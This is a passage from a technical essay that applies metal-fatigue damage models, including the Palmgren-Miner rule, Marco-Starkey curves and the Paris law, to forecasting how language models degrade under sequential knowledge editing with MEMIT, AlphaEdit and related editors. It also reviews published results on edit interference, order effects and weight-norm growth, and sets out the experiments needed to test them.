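Another way to add up damage is to examine how edits disturb one another. In *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026) write each single-fact update as Δ = αβᵀ, where the vector α is the change the edit makes to the output and β determines how strongly a given key triggers it. When the model uses the key kₑ to look up the fact from edit e, it also partly triggers the other edits. In their example, a question about one person's mother tongue activates edits about other people's languages.

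They define the noise on edit e as the squared length of the combined change from all edits, minus the squared length of the change from edit e alone:

$$\text{noise}_e = \Big\|\sum_i \Delta_i k_e\Big\|^2 - \|\Delta_e k_e\|^2 = \sum_{(i,j)\neq(e,e)} (\beta_i^{\top}k_e)(\beta_j^{\top}k_e)(\alpha_i^{\top}\alpha_j)$$

Most of the terms involve two different edits, so the harm from a new edit depends on the edits already in the model. Unwanted changes that point the same way add up to far more than unrelated ones, as in the earlier example of a thousand edits.

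Cao and colleagues measured average noise while editing GPT-2-XL and Llama-3-8B with CounterFact facts. Edit success fell as noise rose, and fell sharply once noise passed a certain level. AlphaEdit triggered the wrong edits much less than MEMIT did, but its performance still declined over a long run.

Cao and colleagues then built an editor, DeltaEdit, to reduce the other source of noise, the overlap between the α vectors. When earlier edits disturb a new fact's key unusually strongly, DeltaEdit makes the new α nearly perpendicular to the changes those edits made. After 3,000 edits to Llama-3, the new CounterFact answer was the model's top choice 93.87% of the time with DeltaEdit, compared with 77.07% with AlphaEdit. On ZsRE, the difference was less than half a percentage point. They attribute this to the answers in ZsRE being less alike, which leaves less interference to remove.

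This is better evidence than a correlation, because reducing the noise, which is the suspected cause, improved edit success. For general capability, the paper offers only a plot in which DeltaEdit shifts the model's representations less than AlphaEdit does. The link between noise and edit success is also loose, since DeltaEdit reduced noise only modestly on GPT-2-XL but prevented much of the decline in success.

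Their definition of noise can also understate damage. If other edits exactly cancelled edit e, the combined change would be zero and the noise would be negative, even though the edit had been erased. The squared length of the unwanted changes alone would be a safer measure.

Summed interference has a useful consequence for mixed streams. Consider a fact that nobody meant to edit, and suppose the model loses it when the total unwanted change reaches a certain length. Let x and y be the fractions of life used by A and B edits, and θ the angle between the average changes that the two types cause. If those averages dominate, failure comes when

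$$x^2 + y^2 + 2xy\cos\theta = 1$$

When θ is zero, this reduces to x + y = 1, the Palmgren-Miner rule. When the changes are at right angles, a model given 200 A edits fails after 1,386 B edits instead of 800, and the damage sum at failure is 1.37.

In this picture the sum is never below 1, because changes in different directions cannot add up to more than changes in the same direction. The rule could therefore predict failure too early but never too late. If a mixed stream fails earlier than the rule predicts, something other than simple addition must be responsible, such as edits that grow larger as the model deteriorates. It also follows that sorting edits by subject can make as much sense as sorting them by difficulty. A thousand corrections to people's native languages may interfere with each other more than a thousand corrections on assorted subjects, even if all the edits are equally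 difficult.

### Data for a real test

A proper test of the rule needs at least two types of edit that a forecaster can tell apart in advance, such as CounterFact and ZsRE facts. It should use the same model, editor, code, batch size and failure threshold throughout, and screen out any edit that is destructive on its own.

The laboratory first measures a life for each type of edit alone, meaning the number of edits the model takes before it fails. Ren and colleagues ran a rough version of this step on Llama-3.1-8B, grouping facts by how confident the model was in its original error and editing each group separately. With ROME, edit success in both groups fell below half its starting value between the checkpoints at 10 and 20 edits, which were too far apart to show whether the lives differed. MEMIT and AlphaEdit did not fail within the 100 edits tested. The laboratory would need to measure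 general capability separately.

These runs also show whether the two types of edit have the same damage curve when damage is plotted against the fraction of life used. A clear difference would already be evidence against the rule. Matching curves would support it but not prove it, because the two types might damage different parts of the model and still reach the same test score.

The main test of the rule is a stream that mixes A and B edits. If the model fails after 400 A edits alone or 1,600 B edits alone, then in a stream with equal numbers of each, A edits account for 80% of the predicted damage, and the result reveals little about how the two combine. One A edit to every four B edits divides the damage evenly, and the rule then predicts failure after 1,000 edits. The edits should be in random order so that a particular sequence does not distort the result. Streams with other ratios,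 such as one to one and one to twelve, would show whether the damage sum at failure depends on the mixture.

Coarse checkpoints could hide a modest error in the rule. If the laboratory knows each life only to within a tenth, with A between 360 and 400, B between 1,440 and 1,600, and the mixed stream between 900 and 1,000, the damage sum could be anything from 0.90 to 1.11. The laboratory can remove most of this uncertainty by going back to saved weights and narrowing each range.

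Scatter between runs is harder to remove. Suppose lives vary by 20% (one standard deviation) from one random order to another. Five runs of each type and five of the even mixture would estimate the damage sum to within about ±0.21, at 95% confidence. That is enough to distinguish a true sum of 0.7 from 1, but not 0.9 from 1. Getting within ±0.1 would take about 23 runs of each.

If the sums are near 0.7 for every mixture, a forecaster can keep the rule and lower the limit from 1 to 0.7. If they range from 0.4 to 1.5 across mixtures, a forecaster who sets the limit low enough to be safe for all of them would retire some models with almost three quarters of their usable life left.

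## Checking whether the order of edits matters

The linear damage rule gives the same forecast for every order of edits, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If changing only the order changes the final damage, which is called a sequence effect, then the rule is wrong for that editor and model. If hard edits do less harm late in a sequence than early in it, a maintainer with a queue of corrections could make the model last longer by leaving the hard edits until last.

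### Two-block tests in metals

Engineers look for sequence effects with a two-block test. They load one metal sample heavily for part of its life and then lightly until it breaks, and they load a second sample in the reverse order. If the linear rule were right, the fractions of life used at each load would sum to 1 for both samples. In practice, the sample that starts with the heavy load usually breaks sooner than the rule predicts, with a sum below 1, and the other usually lasts longer than predicted.

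*Fatigue Failure of Adhesive Joints in Fiber-Reinforced Composite Material Under Step/Variable Amplitude* (2024), a review of more than 100 damage models, attributes the early failures partly to small cracks that the heavy loads start and the light cycles then lengthen. When the light load comes first, there may be no crack yet when the load changes, so the heavy load acts on nearly undamaged metal.

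However, an early overload can extend the life of a part that already has a crack. One heavy load stretches the metal just ahead of the crack's tip. When the load comes off, the surrounding metal squeezes the stretched zone and holds the crack partly shut. Lighter cycles then lengthen the crack more slowly than usual until it has grown through that zone.

Another exception is coaxing, which occurs in some steels. An engineer loads a sample just below its fatigue limit for millions of cycles, then raises the load in small steps. The sample may survive loads that would break a new one, probably because carbon and nitrogen atoms gather around defects in the crystal and make the metal harder to deform. A damage sum that can only increase cannot represent this strengthening.

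Order can also matter when the type of load changes. The same review describes tests that switched stainless steel samples between pulling and twisting. Three refinements of the linear rule all overestimated how long the samples would last. A model that receives corrections about sport and then corrections about medicine may be more like these samples than like samples under heavy and light loads.

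### What damage curves predict

The simplest account of the usual result is a nonlinear damage curve. In 1954, Marco and Starkey proposed that damage grows as a power of the fraction of life used,

$$D = \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{x}$$

where the exponent x depends on the load. Suppose x is 2 for heavy loads and 4 for light ones. Halfway through its life, a sample under heavy loads has 25% of the fatal damage, and a sample under light loads has only 6%. The light-load curve stays flat for longer and rises more steeply at the end.

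If the heavy load comes first and lasts for half of the heavy-load life, the damage at the switch is 0.5² = 0.25. A sample under light loads alone would reach that damage after a fraction r of its life, where r⁴ = 0.25, so r is about 0.71. That leaves 0.29 of a light-load life, and the fractions sum to 0.5 + 0.29 = 0.79.

If the light load comes first and runs for half of its life, the damage at the switch is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The heavy load alone would cause that much damage in a quarter of its life, since 0.25² = 0.0625. It can therefore run for the remaining three quarters, and the fractions of life used add up to 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25.

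In general, if a sample uses a fraction r of its life under a load with exponent x₁ and then switches to a load with exponent x₂, the sum at failure is

$$1 + r - r^{\,x_1/x_2}$$

The formula depends only on the ratio of the exponents. It is a special case of the earlier result that the linear rule fails when two kinds of load have different damage curves. With exponents of 2 and 4, the lowest possible sum for heavy loads first is 0.75, which comes from switching to light loads after a quarter of the heavy-load life. If the two loads alternate finely and use up their lives at the same rate, the sum is 0.90. The linear rule can therefore fail for a well-shuffled stream too, though by less than for a stream sorted into blocks.

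Manson and Halford later estimated the ratio of exponents as (N₁/N₂)^0.4, using only the two lives. The table shows the results of their formula for a switch halfway through the first life.

| Light-load life divided by heavy-load life | Sum at failure, heavy first | Sum at failure, light first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.49 |

Engineers fitted the 0.4 to metals, and there is no reason to expect the same number for language models. But if edits behave at all similarly, a sequence effect will be easiest to find with two kinds of edit whose lives differ greatly. The effect could also run in the opposite direction. Nobody has measured whether the curve rises later for hard edits or for easy ones, and if it rises later for hard edits, putting them first would be safer.

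### Edits sorted by difficulty

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* has the closest thing to a two-block test on a language model. Liu and colleagues ranked the first 4,000 CounterFact edits from easy to hard by the size of the change MEMIT would write for each on the unedited model. They then made the edits in three orders (default, easy to hard, and hard to easy), apparently on Llama-3-8B. They ran each editor with and without NAS, their method of fixing the length of each new value. The results are the CounterFact scores used for CP@60, so 60 or lower counts as collapse, and a ruined model scores about 50.

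| Editor | Edits made | Default order | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1,500 | 81.76 | 82.77 | 54.70 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | 52.85 | 50.32 | 50.76 |
| AlphaEdit with NAS | 1,500 | 86.25 | 84.91 | 87.68 |
| AlphaEdit with NAS | 4,000 | 83.44 | 82.01 | 83.76 |
| MEMIT | 300 | 85.87 | 84.88 | 51.52 |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 50.57 | 50.54 | 50.37 |
| MEMIT with NAS | 300 | 90.56 | 90.76 | 90.94 |
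| MEMIT with NAS | 1,000 | 80.32 | 78.98 | 68.59 |

Without NAS, the hard-first runs collapsed while the other two were still in good condition. This doesn't demonstrate a sequence effect, although it resembles the usual result in metals. After 1,500 edits, one model has received the 1,500 hardest edits and another the 1,500 easiest, so the linear rule also predicts that the first will be in worse condition.

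The rule can closely match the pattern in AlphaEdit's results even if order doesn't change how much damage each edit does. As an invented example, suppose that half of the 4,000 edits are hard and half are easy, and that the model can take 1,250 hard edits or 5,000 easy ones. After 1,500 edits, the damage sum is 1.2 with hard edits first, 0.3 with easy edits first and 0.75 with an even mixture, so only the hard-first model has failed. After all 4,000, the sum is 2.0 in every order and all three models have failed.

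The collapse points of the three runs would be more informative than scores at fixed checkpoints. In the example, the hard-first run fails after 1,250 edits, so the life for hard edits is 1,250. The mixed run fails after 2,000. Its 1,000 hard edits account for 0.8 of the damage, so its 1,000 easy edits account for the other 0.2, and the life for easy edits is 5,000. The rule then predicts that the easy-first run will fail after 2,750 edits, and a clearly different result would be evidence that the order of edits matters. Real edits vary continuously in difficulty, so a laboratory would have to sort them into two groups to run this test.

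At 4,000 edits, the three AlphaEdit runs have received the same edits in different orders, so they can be compared fairly. Without NAS, the comparison is uninformative because all three models have already collapsed. With NAS, the scores differ by only 1.75 points, and hard first does slightly better than easy first. This is some evidence against a large sequence effect for AlphaEdit with NAS. But there is apparently only one run per order, and the score measures editing quality, not general capability. NAS also gives every new value the same length, which probably makes hard and easy edits more alike, so a sequence effect is unlikely to appear here.

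The experiment does support another part of the analogy with metal fatigue. Liu and colleagues measured difficulty before making any edits, and the edits they ranked as hard did far more harm early in the runs. Even with NAS, MEMIT scored about ten points lower after the 1,000 hardest edits than after the 1,000 easiest. The size of the change, measured on the unedited model, therefore seems usable as a measure of load, at least for sorting edits into groups.

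Atul Anand's three AlphaEdit runs on Qwen are better evidence that order matters. They applied the same edits in different orders, and two of the edited models scored near chance on MMLU while the third scored well above it. The orders weren't based on difficulty, so the results don't show whether hard edits should come early or late. AlphaEdit also probably wrote 100 facts at a time. If so, shuffling the facts changed which ones shared a batch, which could explain part of the difference.

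### Early edits that help later ones

*More Edits, More Stable* reports that early edits can help later ones, which looks a lot like coaxing. Ma and colleagues call this the "positive cumulative effect". They observed it over sequences of 20,000 edits in editors that use "lifelong normalization", such as UltraEdit and RLEdit.

For each fact, these editors compute two vectors at the layer they are about to change. One is the layer's input, and the other is a gradient that indicates how the layer's output should move to make the new answer more likely. The editor joins them into a single vector z and rescales every entry:

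$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m}{\sigma}$$

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that entry over all the edits so far, and the editor updates them with every batch. The estimated mean is typically off by about a tenth of a standard deviation after 100 edits and about a hundredth after 10,000. An error in m adds the same unwanted shift to every edit in the batch. As the estimate improves, this shift shrinks and each update depends more on the fact being edited.

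Ma and colleagues prove a version of this argument in which early edits act as extra samples for later estimates. The proof assumes that the typical gradient changes more and more slowly as editing continues. The running estimates settled down in their experiments, but they can't observe the true gradient distribution directly.

If this explanation is right, the benefit lies in the editor's records rather than in the model, so an edited model might lose its advantage if the maintainer restarted the editor and lost m and σ. Coaxing would be different, because a coaxed steel sample stays strong when an engineer moves it to another testing machine.

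An experiment with StableEdit, which Ma and colleagues developed from UltraEdit, partly tests this. StableEdit normally makes 2,000 warm-up edits before the sequence being evaluated. In one variant, the warm-up used 100 examples to estimate the statistics and did not change the weights. Across 27 scores on three models, the variant differed from the full method by an average of 0.52 points in either direction, and its mean score was 0.38 points lower. Ma and colleagues conclude that warm-up works mainly by preparing the statistics.

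This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the small differences suggest, because the total benefit of warm-up is also small. Removing warm-up from StableEdit on Mistral-7B lowered five scores by an average of only 1.2 points. A loss of 0.38 points would be nearly a third of that, although the two figures come from different sets of tests. On Llama-3, one score fell by 2.17 points when the warm-up edits no longer changed the weights. The comparison also has no run without warm-up, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the statistics. It also tests a short warm-up, whereas the original effect came from skipping the first half of a long sequence.

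A crossover experiment would show whether the memory of earlier edits is in the model's weights or in the statistics that the editor collects. After 10,000 edits, a laboratory could apply the same later edits to four copies of the model, pairing edited or original weights with collected or fresh statistics. If both copies with the collected statistics did better, the memory would be in the editor. A maintainer would then need to save the statistics along with the weights, and a forecaster who looked only at the model would miss part of what determines how it responds to later edits.

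Ma and colleagues also moved the warm-up block to different points in the sequence and found that it helped more the earlier it came. This is closer to a test of order, since every run of a given size makes the same number of warm-up and target edits. However, they scored the target edits, which up to 20,000 later edits can overwrite when the warm-up block comes last. Ordinary forgetting could therefore explain much of the result, although it less easily explains why answers to unrelated questions also improved.

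Earlier edits may help less when they come from a different source. In one run on Llama-3, StableEdit made 20,000 edits from the UltraEditBench dataset and then 400 from ZsRE. Edit success on the 400 was 89.45%, compared with 93.32% without the change of dataset. Nobody seems to have run the two datasets in the opposite order, which would have made this a two-block test.

### Two edits to the same subject

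When two edits concern the same subject, which one survives can depend on their order. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing both the team and the citizenship of an athlete called James. In ROME and MEMIT, the key represents only the subject, so the two edits have almost the same key even though they change different facts.

This problem follows from the rank-one update. After the first edit, the matrix returns the value v₁ for the key k. If the second edit uses exactly the same key, the matrix then returns v₂ instead of v₁. Because the editor starts its search for the new value from the matrix's current output, v₂ may still encode part of the first fact, but nothing in the search requires this.

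Duan and colleagues used MEMIT to make pairs of edits to GPT-J. When the two edits shared a subject, their keys pointed in nearly the same direction (a similarity close to 1), and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. They also ran longer sequences of edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, repeating each set-up 30 times. The first edit scored much lower if the last edit was about the same subject.

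In a sequence of edits, this interference affects individual facts but probably not the model as a whole. When Duan and colleagues increased the number of facts per subject from one to three while keeping the total number of edits fixed, edit success fell, but perplexity and locality hardly changed. The problem also appeared in batch editing, where the edits have no order. One key cannot return two different values, so the facts conflict whether the editor writes them together or one at a time.

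Same-subject edits therefore matter mainly to a forecaster who defines failure by edit success rather than general capability. They are probably more common in practice than in CounterFact, whose 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects, so at most 7% of its edits return to a subject already edited. Real corrections often come in groups, as when a politician changes office, party and home town in the same year. An experiment on order should use each subject only once. Otherwise, shuffling the edits changes which facts survive, and edit success can go up or down without any change in the model's general capability.

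### Changing the order of whole tasks

The largest published differences in editing scores between orders of the same edits come from much more varied edits. In *MuEdit*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3-8B on five tasks in turn, with 500 examples for each: factual questions (ZsRE), multilingual knowledge (CKnowEdit), safety (SafeEdit), reading comprehension (SQuAD) and sentiment (SST-2). They tested all five tasks at the end, when the model had received the same edits regardless of order.

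| Task | AlphaEdit, default order | AlphaEdit, best order |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, main score | 0.3009 | 0.5506 |
| CKnowEdit, main score | 0.2873 | 0.6624 |
| SafeEdit | 0.2778 | 0.3396 |
| SQuAD | 0.6984 | 0.7016 |
| SST-2 | 0.8620 | 0.8803 |

Every task improved under the best order, which suggests that this order reduced total interference. If it had only changed which tasks were forgotten, some would probably have improved and others worsened, since moving one task to the end protects it but exposes another. However, each column shows a single order, and the scores measure how well the edits lasted, not general capability.

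Liang and colleagues chose the best order with a measure they call the Conflict Index. Each task has its own keys to protect and therefore its own set of directions in which AlphaEdit can safely write. If tasks i and j have dᵢ and dⱼ safe directions, and dᵢⱼ of them are safe for both, the index for one layer is

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{d_{ij}}{\min(d_i,\,d_j)}$$

and the full index is the average over the edited layers. If each task has 1,000 safe directions and they share 300, the index is 0.7. The best order is the one with the smallest total conflict between neighbouring tasks, which the method finds by checking all 120 orders of five tasks.

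The index can't show whether it matters which block comes first in a two-block test, because Cᵢⱼ equals Cⱼᵢ and so an order and its exact reverse always have the same total. If AlphaEdit did much better in one direction than in the other, the index would not predict the difference. Running the best order backwards would be an easy and informative experiment, because it would keep the same tasks next to each other and change only which came first.

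Liang and colleagues also developed their own editor, Mu-Edit, and ran it on seven tasks in 50 random orders. They report intervals of 0.7868 to 0.8815 for ZsRE and 0.8403 to 0.8819 for SST-2, which they label 95% confidence intervals for the mean. The intervals are probably closer to the range of individual results. For three of the seven tasks, the upper limit equals the best order's score to four decimal places, which would be an odd coincidence for a confidence limit on a mean. If the intervals are roughly ranges, order changes the ZsRE score by about nine points and the SST-2 score by about four. If the label is correct, the variation is much greater, because the ZsRE interval would imply a standard deviation of about 0.17 between orders.

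Part of this variation comes from the editor's design. By default, Mu-Edit protects only the two tasks before the current one, so a different order leaves different tasks unprotected. As with lifelong normalization, the effect on the model depends partly on what the editor keeps track of.

### A clean test

To test whether order matters, a laboratory has to give every copy of a model the same edits in different orders and compare the copies before they fail. As before, suppose that the model can take 400 A edits or 1,600 B edits. The laboratory could make 140 A edits and 560 B edits, each 35% of the number the model can take, which brings the damage sum to 0.7. Some copies would get all the A edits first, some would get all the B edits first, and others would get the edits in a random order.

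The Marco-Starkey curves show how large the difference could be. Suppose the exponents are 2 for A and 4 for B, the model starts at 0.6275 on MMLU, and the failure threshold is 0.44. If the drop in score is proportional to D, the model ends at about 0.48 with A first and 0.59 with B first. If A and B have the same curve, the order doesn't matter. Stopping too early would hide the effect, because the two scores would differ by only about 0.003 after 40 A edits and 160 B edits. Stopping too late would also hide it, as happened in the AlphaEdit runs without NAS.

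The laboratory should then continue each sorted run with more edits of its second kind until the model fails. With these curves, the damage sum at failure would be about 0.76 if A comes first and 1.23 if B comes first. These sums are more useful to a forecaster than a difference in scores because they measure the linear rule's error.

Several precautions would rule out the other explanations for the published results:

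- Every model should take the same tests of general capability. If the laboratory also reports edit success, it should show early and late edits apart, because recent edits have had less time to be overwritten.
- If the editor writes in batches, each batch should contain the same facts in every order, so that reordering moves whole batches.
- If the editor keeps running statistics, every copy should start with the same ones.
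- The laboratory should record the size of each update as the editor writes it, since the ranking on the unedited model may no longer hold late in a run.
- Each sorted order needs several runs, with a new shuffle inside each block.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the scores vary between shuffles. Anand's three scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15. With that much variation, the laboratory would need about 30 runs of each order for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.48 and 0.59. But two of Anand's three models had already collapsed, and the scores of healthier models should vary less. If their standard deviation is 0.05, five runs of each order are enough.

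If putting hard edits first consistently does more harm, a maintainer should make the easy edits first when there is a choice, and a forecaster should set the damage limit using the hard-first runs. If putting easy edits first consistently does more harm, the advice reverses. Shuffling the facts inside a block might also change the score as much as swapping the blocks does. Sorting by difficulty would then be pointless, and the forecaster would have to run several random orders and report the range of edit counts at which the model failed.

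## Forecasting damage that speeds up as it accumulates

A damage curve such as Marco and Starkey's describes an accelerating decline but does not explain it. Engineers who model crack growth start from the cause. As a crack lengthens, the stress at its tip rises, which makes the crack grow faster. Repeated edits can enlarge a model's weights through similar feedback. If that growth follows a known law, a forecaster can measure it early in a run and extrapolate, instead of editing copies of the model until they fail.

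### The Paris law

In 1963, the engineers Paul Paris and Fazil Erdogan published a law for the speed at which a fatigue crack grows:

$$\frac{da}{dN} = C\,(\Delta K)^m$$

Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of load cycles, and C and m are constants for the material (this C is unrelated to the matrix C in the editing formula). ΔK measures how much the stress near the crack's tip varies during a cycle. It equals YΔσ√(πa), where Δσ is the range of the applied stress and Y depends on the shape of the part. A longer crack therefore has a higher ΔK even if Δσ stays the same.

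If m is 2 and the load is constant, the crack grows at a rate proportional to its own length, which makes the growth exponential:

$$\frac{da}{dN} = (\pi C Y^2 \Delta\sigma^2)\,a \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = a_0\,e^{\pi C Y^2 \Delta\sigma^2 N}$$

Suppose a 1-millimetre crack doubles in length in 100,000 cycles. With m = 2, every further doubling also takes 100,000 cycles, so the crack reaches 8 millimetres after 300,000. With m = 4, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the crack reaches 8 millimetres after 175,000 cycles, and the formula gives an infinite length at 200,000. Both exponents are realistic, since m is between about 2 and 4 for most metals. The duration of the first doubling is therefore not enough to choose between the two forecasts.

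Under the Paris law, a crack's growth per load cycle is a function of its length multiplied by a function of the load, so the linear damage rule is exact if the part always breaks at the same crack length. The law holds only in the middle of a crack's life. Very short cracks may not grow at all, and cracks close to fracture grow faster than the law predicts.

### Why later edits get larger

Liu and colleagues derived a similar law for the weight norm of an edited matrix. They began with an identity for a rank-one edit of a single fact, in the simple case where the matrix C in the editing formula is the identity:

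$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The identity follows from the fact that the squared weight norm equals the sum of the squared lengths of W's outputs for any full set of perpendicular unit inputs. If one of these inputs points along the edited key k, its squared output length is ‖v_old‖²/‖k‖² before the edit and ‖v_new‖²/‖k‖² after it. The other outputs stay the same because the rank-one update affects only the part of an input that lies along k. For any other C, the same identity holds for the matrix WC^½, which gives more weight to the directions that ordinary keys use most. MEMIT makes only part of the change it aims for, but the identity still holds for a single-fact edit if v_new is the value the matrix actually returns afterwards.

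An edit therefore increases the matrix's norm whenever the new value is longer than the old one, which usually seems to be the case. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, and the norm rose with every update. One likely reason is that the editor makes the new value by adding a correction to the old one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular, and adding a perpendicular vector to another always produces a longer one.

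If the corrections stayed the same size, however, the squared norm would rise in a straight line. Exponential growth requires the corrections to grow with the matrix, and the evidence for that is a set of fitted measurements. Liu and colleagues found that the length of the keys hardly changed during a run, so 1/‖k‖² is roughly a constant, K. The average squared lengths of the new and old values both rose in a straight line with the squared norm:

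$$\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 \approx s_{\text{new}}\|W\|^2 + b_{\text{new}}, \qquad \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2 \approx s_{\text{old}}\|W\|^2 + b_{\text{old}}$$

The slope for new values was consistently the steeper of the two. Write x for the average squared norm, and define ρ = 1 + K(s_new − s_old) and γ = (b_new − b_old)/(s_new − s_old). Substituting the two lines into the identity gives

$$x_n + \gamma = \rho\,(x_{n-1} + \gamma) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_n = \rho^n (x_0 + \gamma) - \gamma$$

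Since ρ is greater than 1, the squared norm grows exponentially, much like a crack with m = 2. The first identity is a theorem, but the exponential growth is only as reliable as the fitted lines, which cover the range of norms seen in the experiments.

Data from Liu and colleagues fit the exponential over that range. When they plotted the logarithm of the norm against the number of MEMIT edits, the points lay close to a straight line for both Llama-3 and GPT-J. Longer runs do not follow the same curve. Zhang and colleagues recorded the norm of one GPT-J layer over 10,000 MEMIT edits. It rose from 105.5 to 5,590 in the first 2,000 edits, a 53-fold increase, and to 20,947 by the end, about 199 times its original size. If it had kept growing 53-fold every 2,000 edits, it would have ended more than 400 million times its original size. GPT-J had probably collapsed by 2,000 edits, so the exponential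 may have held for as long as a forecaster needs it. But fitting the curve to a whole run, including the part after the collapse, will underestimate how fast the norm grows beforehand.

### Accelerating growth without an order effect

In this model, the order of the edits doesn't necessarily matter, even when earlier damage makes later edits more harmful. An edit of kind i multiplies x + γᵢ by ρᵢ, so it would leave the value x = −γᵢ, called its fixed point, unchanged. If every kind of edit has the same fixed point, a run multiplies x + γ by a series of factors, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. If the language model also always fails at the same norm, the linear damage rule is exact.

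With different fixed points, the order does matter. Suppose a block of A edits multiplies x + γ_A by P_A in total, and a block of B edits multiplies x + γ_B by P_B. The squared norm after A then B, minus the squared norm after B then A, is

$$(P_A - 1)(P_B - 1)(\gamma_A - \gamma_B)$$

In an invented example, the squared norm starts at 1, both factors are 1.5, γ_A is 0.5 and γ_B is 0. The squared norm ends at 2.625 if A comes first and 2.5 if B comes first, so the norms differ by about 2.5%. This difference is small given how far apart the fixed points are.

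Liu and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over sampled edits, so their results do not show whether easy and hard edits share a fixed point. A laboratory could find out by fitting separate lines for each kind, which would require only a few hundred edits of each and no capability tests.

### Extrapolating from the first 100 edits

Suppose the norm of an edited matrix is 1.10 times its original value after 100 edits, and that earlier runs with the same editor and model failed when this ratio reached 2. A linear forecast adds 0.10 per 100 edits and reaches 2 at 1,000 edits. An exponential forecast multiplies the ratio by 1.10 every 100 edits and reaches 2 after 100 × ln 2 / ln 1.10, or about 727 edits. If the growth is exponential, anyone relying on the linear forecast would keep the model in service for about 273 edits too many.

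Other growth laws fit the same first measurement. If the corrections stay the same size and are unrelated to the existing weights, the squared norm grows linearly. If the norm grows like a crack with m = 4, it grows faster than exponentially.

| Growth law | Ratio after 200 edits | Ratio after 500 edits | Edits until the ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm rises in a straight line | 1.19 | 1.43 | 1,429 |
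| Norm rises in a straight line | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1,000 |
| Norm rises exponentially | 1.21 | 1.61 | 727 |
| Norm grows like a crack with m = 4 | 1.22 | 1.83 | 550 |

The longest forecast is 2.6 times the shortest, although the four curves differ by only 0.03 after 200 edits. Sampling error would hide such small differences in a test score, but the weight norm has none, because the forecaster can calculate it exactly from the weights after every edit. The remaining variation comes from which facts are edited first, and averaging over several random orders reduces it. By 300 edits, the ratios range from 1.28 to 1.38, which should be enough to choose between the laws.

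Even Liu and colleagues' law doesn't give a single forecast from one measurement, because the result depends on the constant γ. Suppose the ratio is 1.10 at 100 edits. If γ equals the original squared norm, the ratio reaches 2 at about 918 edits. If γ is minus half of the original squared norm, the ratio reaches 2 at about 555 edits. A forecaster therefore needs at least two measurements after the start to fit both ρ and γ, and more to check that the curve has the right shape.

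### Whether the norm can stand for damage

These forecasts assume that the model fails at a known norm. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* suggests why a large norm might cause failure. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. If editing makes some layers' outputs much larger, those outputs dominate the total. Before editing, layer 8 of Llama-3 contributed about 1% of the total length of the layers' outputs. After 10,000 MEMIT edits it contributed almost 40%, and the five edited layers together contributed 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" because it helps the edits succeed but reduces the influence of information from other layers.

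The same experiment shows that a critical norm would be hard to transfer from one editor to another. After 10,000 edits, the norm had grown more than tenfold with MEMIT and about twofold with AlphaEdit. A limit set at tenfold growth would not have flagged the AlphaEdit model, although in Zhang and colleagues' runs, AlphaEdit's GLUE scores on Llama-3 collapse after about 8,000 edits. A limit of twofold or less might suit both editors, but neither study gives the norm when the model failed.

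Norm growth can also be harmless. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, found that the weight norm of Llama-2-7B also rose during ordinary training, including continued training on 20 billion tokens of Python code. They believe this does no damage because all the matrices grow together, whereas editing enlarges only a few. If they are right, the damage variable should be the norm of the edited layers relative to the others. The absolute and relative norms rise together when a model is only edited, but they would diverge if someone fine-tuned the whole model between rounds of edits.

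The best test of the norm holds it fixed while changing something else. *O-Edit* (Cai and Cao, 2024) introduced an editor that makes each update nearly perpendicular to earlier updates and to directions that matter for ordinary text. A stricter version, O-Edit+, removes any remaining overlap. This also makes the total change to the weights smaller, so Cai and Cao tried four cruder ways of shrinking MEMIT's changes to about the same size. The score in the table averages edit success, success on paraphrases and locality for Mistral-7B.

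| Editor | Size of total change, 500 edits | Score, 500 edits | Size of total change, 1,500 edits | Score, 1,500 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 168 | 0.32 | 681 | 0.10 |
| Fewer steps in the search for each new value | 106 | 0.36 | 355 | 0.12 |
| Random entries of each update set to zero | 102 | 0.40 | 367 | 0.13 |
| Random directions removed from each update | 109 | 0.42 | 366 | 0.11 |
| Every update scaled down | 102 | 0.40 | 359 | 0.12 |
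| O-Edit+ | 109 | 0.65 | 361 | 0.52 |

After 1,500 edits, the total change is almost the same size for O-Edit+ and the four crude methods, yet O-Edit+ scores at least four times as high. Cai and Cao conclude that a small change is necessary for successful sequential editing but not sufficient. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, but it is doubtful that a small change is necessary, because O-Edit+ scored 0.52 with a total change of 361, while MEMIT scored only 0.32 with a total change of 168. A model can evidently tolerate a larger change if it is in the right directions.

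Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for general ability when they added random noise of a fixed size to different groups of directions in Llama-3's weight matrices. Noise in a matrix's strongest directions sharply reduced GLUE scores, while the same amount in the weakest directions did almost no harm.

The norm also doesn't show how unevenly a matrix has grown. In the GPT-J layer whose norm grew 199-fold, the sum of the absolute values of the entries rose less than sixfold. If the growth had been spread evenly, both would have risen by the same factor, so most of it must be in a tiny fraction of the entries. The norm is still useful when the editor, the model and the kind of fact stay the same, because the growth then probably goes to similar places in every run. A forecaster can measure the norm at failure in a few trial runs and use it as the limit for later ones.

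### The condition number

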